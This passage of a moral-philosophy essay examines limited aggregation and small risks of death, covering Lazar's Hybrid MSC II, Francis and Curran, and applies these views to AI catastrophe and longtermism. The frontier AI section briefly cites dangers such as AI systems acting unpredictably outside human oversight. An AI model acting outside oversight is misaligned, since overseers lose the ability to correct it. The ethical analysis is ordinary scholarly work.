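In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues that no form of limited aggregation can deal with risk, and that we should accept full aggregation instead. Wu restates the argument with three cases in *Aggregation and Reductio*. In the first, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one in a zillion chance that someone else dies. You should snap, just as you may drive to the pharmacy to get someone an aspirin. In the second, a snap cures a zillion headaches and kills one random member of another zillion people. Supporters of limited aggregation will want to say that you must not snap. In the third, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery, and at the end whoever holds the winning ticket dies. Pressing all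 the buttons is just like the second case, even though each press is just like the first.

Hybrid MSC II avoids the contradiction by permitting the snap in the second case, because nobody on either side has a claim and you may therefore do what is best overall. Lazar openly accepts this for a case in which one of a billion people is certain to die. On his view, enough headaches can outweigh that person's life unless the rescuer knows who it is, in which case no number can.

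Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reports that Horton finds this combination bizarre. Horton also thinks it fails to capture the intuition behind limited aggregation, that headaches do not add up to a death. Rüger raised a similar objection to ex ante contractualism, and in a later thesis, *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), defended an alternative that compares the expected strongest complaint against each option. If someone is certain to die under an option, the strongest complaint against it is a complaint about death, whoever that person turns out to be.

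Lazar replies that claims should depend on what the rescuer knows, and refers anyone who disagrees to ex post MSC. Steuwer gives a simple argument against this, using a trapped miner who may be Anne, Beth or Carla. If it is Anne, we should save her rather than cure any number of sore throats. The same is true if it is Beth or Carla, so we should start the rescue without waiting to learn who it is. If there are enough people the miner could be, Lazar's principle lets us cure the sore throats instead, although we know this would be wrong once we learned who the miner was, whoever it was. Lazar does say that duties depend on the evidence a diligent person would have, so we may have to ask who the miner is, but sometimes there is nobody to ask.

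Francis, whose own view also lets trivial harms outweigh an anonymous death, defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. On one estimate, air pollution kills about 3.3 million people a year. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Their benefits are trivial compared with a death, but it is far from obvious that production must stop. Francis finds a ban much more plausible if production, instead of polluting the air, leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, even though there would probably be fewer victims.

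Many people will react in the same way, which is enough for Francis to answer the charge that there is no intuitive difference. It is less clear why they react this way, because the cases also differ in whether deaths can be traced to their cause. Anyone could trace the allergic deaths to the chemical, but pollution from one industry mixes with everyone else's, so nobody could trace a particular death to the screens on a plane. A better test would keep the chemical but make it impossible to find out who has the allergy. If a ban still seems right, the reaction does not depend on being able to identify the victims.

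Another question is what counts as knowing who someone is. In another of Francis's cases, a virus will kill Superman and substantially harm everyone else in the city, but each of these lesser harms is just too small to be relevant to certain death. The rescuer knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If the rescuer identifies the victim as "Superman", one person faces certain death and the rescuer must save him. If the rescuer uses legal names, two people each face a 1/2 risk of death, and the other harms may count. Francis proposes describing people so that each person's risk matches their own assessment of it, but only for cases in which rescuer and victims have the same information. Lazar's principle also needs a rule of this kind.

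Wu suggests that supporters of limited aggregation could instead reject the principles that connect single choices with series. Those principles cause trouble even without uncertainty. Suppose that 40 arms outweigh two lives, that 1,600 fingers outweigh 80 arms, and that no number of fingers outweighs a life. On Monday a rescuer saves 40 arms rather than two lives, on Tuesday 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms, and on Wednesday one life rather than 3,200 fingers. In total the rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but could have saved twice as many of each. If limited aggregation has this result anyway, its supporters can forbid the snap that kills one person in a zillion and still permit each button. They would then have less reason to prefer the hybrid to ex post MSC, since the main objection to ex post MSC was its treatment of series.

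### Adding up other people's risks

A different objection is that Lazar's principle combines the risks of separate people as if one person faced them all. Frick raised it against ex post views, and Francis makes it precise with a set of lotteries. In Fair Lottery, 99 million people each hold one ticket out of 100 million, and anyone whose ticket is drawn dies. In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds all 99 million of those tickets. In both cases, the rescuer can stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. Francis assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant to near-certain death, but that 99 million broken fingers are worse in total than one death.

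The chance that someone dies is 99% in both lotteries, so ex post views treat them alike and forbid saving the fingers. But if Bill holds one ticket and nobody else holds any, the rescuer may surely save the fingers, since Bill's risk is only one in 100 million. So on ex post views, the fingers count when only Bill is at risk but stop counting when other people hold tickets too, even though none of them faces a greater risk than Bill. Francis thinks this fails to respect the separateness of persons.

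Hybrid MSC II treats the two lotteries differently, so it is not an ex post view in Francis's sense. Ted has a claim that no number of fingers can outweigh, whereas nobody in Fair Lottery has a claim, and the rescuer may save the fingers. But the objection does apply to the fourth step, where a sum of interests can cancel a claim. The people with fingers at stake have claims when Bill is the only ticket holder. They lose those claims in Fair Lottery, because the other tickets bring the expected deaths to 0.99 and anyone would have to accept a broken finger to prevent that. Francis's version of the individualist restriction forbids this kind of dependence on numbers.

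Lazar accepts the dependence and argues that duties of rescue require it. Otherwise, a person would not have to bear any more risk to save a billion people from a 1/2 chance of death than to save one. He also argues that a hybrid without sums faces a dilemma. Suppose Xavier may get a headache and each member of a crowd has a small risk of death. If we compare the headache with one undiscounted death, Xavier has no claim even against a single person with a one in a billion risk. If we discount the death first, Xavier can keep a claim however many deaths the rescuer should expect, while nobody in the crowd has a claim.

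Francis proposes a position between these. On this view, whether a claim stays relevant depends on the full harm the person might suffer, while whether it makes other claims irrelevant depends on that harm discounted by its probability. A tiny risk of death therefore always counts against a certain death, but it cannot stop headaches from counting. The rescuer then adds up the expected losses for all the relevant claims. This gives the same verdicts as Lazar's principle in the cases above, and it settles relevance one person at a time.

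It also avoids a problem with Lazar's fifth step, which judges relevance against a whole set of claims. In an example that keeps the invented factor of a thousand, twenty people each face a 1/10,000 risk of death, and 50,000 others will certainly get a headache. Each of the twenty has the equivalent of 100 headaches at stake. The 50,000 headaches weigh only 500 times as much as each person's risk, so all twenty have claims. Together those claims weigh as much as 2,000 headaches, which makes each headache irrelevant, so the rescuer must protect the twenty. But if the rescuer faces the same choice in twenty separate rounds, each with one person at risk and 2,500 headaches, the headaches outweigh the claim and the rescuer should prevent them every time.

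So the hybrid can also permit each round while forbidding the series as a whole, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Lazar's argument about repetition covers only series in which each person at risk already lacked a claim in a single round. Judging relevance in the fifth step against one claim at a time would remove the problem without changing the verdicts in Lazar's own cases.

Francis thinks that anyone who abandons the individualist restriction owes another explanation of why headaches do not add up to a death. Lazar's explanation is that people cannot complain about not getting a cure they would have to give up for someone else's sake. But this fits poorly with his hybrid principle. In the series of 9,000 rounds, every headache sufferer would have to give up the cure to prevent 9/10 of an expected death, yet the principle allows the rescuer to cure them all.

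### Uncertain rescues

Steuwer suggests that the faults of ex post views also cast doubt on Lazar's hybrid, because it has an ex post component. But the hybrid handles the case that caused the most trouble for ex post MSC. In that case, Uncertain Rescue, a tiny chance that Anne is already dead let enough sore throats outweigh her rescue. On the hybrid, this chance slightly lowers Anne's ex ante interest without giving the people with sore throats claims of their own. If the chance is 1%, her interest is 99/100 of a life. Anyone would have to put up with a sore throat for that, so the sore throats are irrelevant and the rescuers must go.

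The hybrid also handles the reverse case, in which Anne is almost certainly dead and the money could relieve many people's chronic pain. Her ex ante interest here is so small that the pain is relevant to it, so the rescuers may relieve the pain if enough people have it.

The sinking ship case is harder for the hybrid. Enough small benefits to others can justify leaving the rescuers ashore if the possible survivor could be any of the 10,000 people on board, but not if the rescuers know that it is Anne. The hybrid again gives priority to known victims because of its ex ante part, so Steuwer, who favors ex ante views, is not well placed to object.

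Walen rejects the other views' shared assumption that one model of risk must fit every case. Sometimes people's claims align because those who might turn out to have conflicting claims have a duty to waive them for others' sake. Walen would judge those cases by people's prospects. Where a conflict is known and nobody has a duty to waive their claim, Walen would judge by outcomes. Policymakers need no separate view of the total risk if they are merely affirming that individual choices are permissible. If they are regulating to address a problem that many choices create together, they should assess the regulation as their own act, using whichever model fits.

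This could explain why a government may let people drive to the shop for popcorn, even though some trips will be fatal. It helps less with the trees beside the highway, because the authority plants those itself. It also depends heavily on whether a law merely affirms a permission or regulates an emergent problem, and many traffic laws seem to do both.

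## Small risks of catastrophe for very many people, including from frontier AI

Suppose each of a hundred million people faces a one in a million risk of death. If the risks are independent, about a hundred people will die, and almost certainly between 60 and 140. If the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a one in a million chance that all hundred million die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's prospects and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

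Views based only on prospects therefore treat the two situations alike, though views based on outcomes need not. But Steuwer points out that an outcome-based view goes badly wrong if it counts only the claim of "someone", meaning whoever would be worst off in each outcome. With correlated risks, this is a claim against death discounted to a millionth of its strength, because that is the chance that anyone dies. The claim is equally weak whether the catastrophe would kill one person or a hundred million. If it is too weak to compete with a sore throat, the view implies that we should cure sore throats rather than prevent the catastrophe. Steuwer concludes that a view based on outcomes should count the claims of everyone who would die in the worst case.

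### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that, even then, limited aggregation may give catastrophes very little weight. Longtermists hold that we can often do most good by improving the prospects of people in the very far future, because there may be so many of them. Most such efforts change each person's prospects only slightly, so Curran tests longtermism with a case that also has this feature, called Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist, Arthur, can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of a hundred million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve this risk. The research would prevent 50 expected deaths and the treatment ten.

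Curran argues that anyone sceptical about aggregation must still treat the patients. Judged by prospects, each patient stands to lose their life, while each citizen faces a five in ten million risk of losing theirs. To show that such small risks are irrelevant, Curran uses a version of the duties of rescue test. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He has to cross and help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If Harry may not put his tiny risk ahead of the child's life, the citizens' tiny risks do not count against the patients' lives either.

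Judged by outcomes, the case for the research would be stronger if the risks were independent, because Arthur could then tell the patients that about fifty other people would die if he treated them. But an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which fifty people die. Arthur is almost certain that nobody else will die as a result of his treating the patients. Curran therefore discounts each of the hundred million possible deaths separately, which leaves a hundred million very weak complaints, and argues that adding them up would be disrespectful to the patients.

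Curran says that the complaints are weak because Arthur can change the risk so little, and that they therefore remain weak even when a catastrophe is quite likely to begin with. Curran allows exceptions for the few actions that reliably affect the far future, such as leaving money in trust, and perhaps for cases where future people would be so badly off that their interests deserve extra weight.

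Curran's argument about outcomes depends on looking at one decision at a time. Suppose two million philanthropists face the same choice, each with ten patients and a country of their own, and the catastrophes are independent of one another. If they all pay for treatment, they save 20 million patients. If they all fund research, they prevent one catastrophe on average, which would have killed a hundred million people, and have about a 63% chance of preventing at least one. Someone deciding for all of them could reasonably expect to save lives through research, but no single philanthropist could. Curran admits that the argument would also rule out much ordinary work against natural disasters. The argument may therefore count against limited aggregation rather than longtermism, and Curran leaves both conclusions open.

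### Francis's defence of small risks

Francis reaches the opposite verdict in a similar case, Deaths vs Risks of Death. There is a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, and a hundred Texans face certain death. The rescuer knows everyone's name and can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which would prevent 800 deaths in expectation.

Francis starts with a lottery that will kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random. A rescuer who can stop it should do so rather than save one Californian, so the New Yorkers' claims must be relevant to a claim against certain death. Under Francis's individualist restriction, a New Yorker's claim would still be relevant if she were the only one in the lottery. It must also stay relevant if everyone's risk is tied to the same event, because her own risk is unchanged. The New Yorkers' claims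 therefore count in Deaths vs Risks of Death, and 800 expected deaths outweigh a hundred.

This challenges Curran's treatment of outcomes, which counts a person's small risk when other people's risks are independent of it but not when they are correlated with it. Curran can reply that what matters is what Arthur can say to the patients, and that Arthur cannot honestly tell them he expects to save anyone else. Francis does not think that protecting the New Yorkers would disrespect the Texans, even if it turned out to be wrong.

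Curran also considers the suggestion that Arthur should first decide which deaths are relevant and then discount them. Curran objects that this would forbid a new flight path that saves many passengers time but carries a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. The islander's possible death, taken at full strength, would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant. Francis's own view, "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance", avoids this because the islander's claim counts at full strength only in deciding whether that claim is itself relevant. The claim is discounted for probability in deciding whether it excludes the passengers' claims, and it is then too weak to do so.

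The drawback is that Francis has to give up the usual explanation of relevance. On Voorhoeve's account, Harry's claim is irrelevant to the child's because he must cross the road despite the tiny risk to himself. On Francis's view, Harry's claim is relevant, so Francis needs another explanation of why Harry may not stay where he is.

### What Lazar's principle says about Arthur

Lazar can keep the link with duties of rescue and still favor the research. Hybrid MSC II covers choices in which each option puts only one group at risk, so suppose the research would eliminate a risk of five in ten million. None of the hundred million citizens has a claim, because each would have a duty to accept such a small risk to save ten lives.

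If a person would have to give up saving her own life to prevent 50 expected deaths, the patients have no claims either, and Arthur may do what is best overall, which is to fund the research. If she would not, the patients have claims. But then nobody would have to give up saving their own life to save ten others, so the possible deaths in the catastrophe are relevant to the patients' claims taken together. Fifty expected deaths outweigh ten, so the claims are defeated and Arthur may again fund the research. It also makes no difference whether the risks are independent or correlated, because the principle multiplies each possible death by its probability and adds up the results.

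This contradicts Curran's claim in an earlier version of the argument, *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), that the argument applies to every partially aggregative view Curran knew of. Both versions list Lazar's paper among such views. Curran could still object that Lazar's sum of 50 deaths doesn't correspond to anything Arthur expects to happen. Lazar discounts harms in proportion to their probability, and says of ex post MSC that this is for simplicity. Someone who thinks very small probabilities deserve less than proportional weight could keep the rest of the principle and side with Curran.

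### Imposing a small risk on everyone

Arthur could reduce a risk that he had not created. In the next example, which applies Hybrid MSC II but is not Lazar's, a project creates the risk. Suppose the project would expose each of eight billion people to a 1/10,000,000 risk of death, or 800 expected deaths in total, and would spare each member of some other group a headache. As in the earlier examples, a life counts as a million headaches, and the invented factor for "sufficiently outweighed" is a thousand.

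Each person's risk then weighs as much as a tenth of a headache, so preventing a hundred headaches is enough to remove that person's claim. The people with headaches have no claims either, because anyone would have to bear a headache to prevent 800 expected deaths. The principle therefore falls back on total expected well-being, and the project may go ahead if it spares more than 800 million people a headache. This holds whether about 800 people are sure to die or there is a one in ten million chance that everyone will die.

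| Risk to each of eight billion people | Expected deaths | Weight of each person's risk, in headaches | Do headaches count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000,000 | 800 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1/10,000 | 800,000 | 100 | Yes |
| 1/1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 | No |
| 1/100 | 80 million | 10,000 | No |

At a risk of 1/100, everyone has a claim against the project, and no number of headaches can justify it, though saving lives might. At the assumed threshold, a person would have to accept a 1/100 risk of death to save ten others, so a project that saves at least ten lives removes the claims of all eight billion people. Whether the project is justified then depends on total well-being, so it would have to save more than 80 million lives or do as much good in other ways. Oddly, headaches count towards the total again, because there are no claims left to exclude them.

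These claims hardly matter in practice, though, when everyone is at risk. A benefit is too trivial to count only if each person's risk weighs at least a thousand times as much. Such benefits could add up to more than the total risk only if the beneficiaries outnumbered the people at risk by more than a thousand to one. With eight billion people at risk, there would have to be more than eight trillion beneficiaries. Unless the project benefits an enormous number of future people, Hybrid MSC II gives the same verdict as maximizing expected well-being. It gives special protection to small groups whose losses would bring trivial benefits to far larger ones.

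### Repeated risks to the same people

Lazar's argument that the hybrid permits long series assumes that each round puts new people at risk. If the same eight billion people bear a 1/10,000,000 risk every time, each of them will have faced a total risk of almost 1/100 after 100,000 rounds.

Suppose that each round spares a new group of people a headache. If we decide on each round separately, no one ever has a claim against it, because risks that people have already survived no longer count. But everyone at risk has a claim if we decide on all 100,000 rounds at once. The hybrid therefore permits each round on its own but forbids the series. It seems right to forbid the series, since each person would face a serious danger, and wrong to approve the rounds one at a time.

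If the same people also receive the benefits each time, the benefits add up too. Over 100,000 rounds, avoiding 100,000 headaches is a substantial benefit to one person, and the benefits remain as relevant to the risks as they were in the first round. To judge a repeated risk fully, we therefore need to know who benefits from each round as well as who is in danger.

### Frontier AI

Lazar mentions AI only as a reason to want formal versions of ethical theories, so any verdict on AI catastrophe is an application of the principle, not Lazar's own view. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes potential benefits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), including faster drug discovery, more efficient manufacturing and logistics, better decisions in organizations, and changes to education and research. The dangers it describes include help with biological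 or cyber weapons, systems that act unpredictably outside human oversight, and economic or political instability.

Some of these benefits would save lives, so they are relevant to any risk of death. If developing a system carried a 1/1,000 risk of killing everyone alive, the expected death toll would be eight million. Under Hybrid MSC II, whether development was permissible would depend on whether new drugs and other benefits outweighed those expected deaths. A developer could not dismiss the danger on the grounds that each person's risk is small, but the principle would not forbid development merely because many of the benefits are conveniences.

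The people in danger would also benefit, which complicates the division into two groups. Each person's claim depends on their overall prospects. If new medicines would lower a sick person's risk of death by 1/50 and a possible catastrophe would raise it by 1/100, development is in that person's interest. A healthy young person might face the same danger and gain much less. The conflict would then be between people whose prospects improve and those whose prospects worsen, which an average for the whole population would not show.

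All of this requires a probability, and Lazar's paper deals only with choices with defined probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI presents a deeper problem than missing probabilities, because nobody can list all the possible catastrophes. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Many possible harms from AI have never happened, and nobody has thought of them.

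*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the work regularly. US terrorism insurers already do an exercise of this kind, estimating their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. In the paper's formal model, repeating the process identifies catastrophes that no one had imagined before, and the estimates are better than those based only on past events. The process could supply the numbers that Lazar's principle needs, but the total would leave out the risk from catastrophes that remain unimagined.

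A developer also has more than two options, since it could build the system now, build it later with better safeguards, or never build it. If delaying would keep most of the benefits and remove most of the risk, immediate development is not justified just because it is better than never building the system. Hybrid MSC II compares only two options, so it cannot settle the choice among all three.

The principle may also be too lenient towards people who create risks, because the duties-of-rescue test concerns only forgone help. Even if someone would have to give up being rescued for the sake of others, it doesn't follow that she must let them endanger her, and many people think harming is harder to justify than failing to help. Lazar applies the principle to risks that drivers impose, and a stricter standard for imposed risks would need its own argument.

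Consent raises a similar problem. On Lazar's account, only the person who has a claim can waive it. But when a risk is so small that nobody has a claim, there is nothing to waive, and Hybrid MSC II gives no weight to people's refusal. Anyone who thinks a company may not take even a one-in-ten-million risk of killing eight billion people without their permission must appeal to something else.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, which they call very conservative, of at least 100 trillion people to come. If each of those lives counted as a loss, a 1/10,000,000 risk of extinction would add ten million expected losses to the 800 expected deaths among people now alive. Lazar's principle does not settle whether it is a loss when someone is never born, which is a question for population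 ethics. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. But where nobody has a claim, Hybrid MSC II goes by total expected well-being, so if that total includes people who might never exist, the result will usually depend on how many of them there are.
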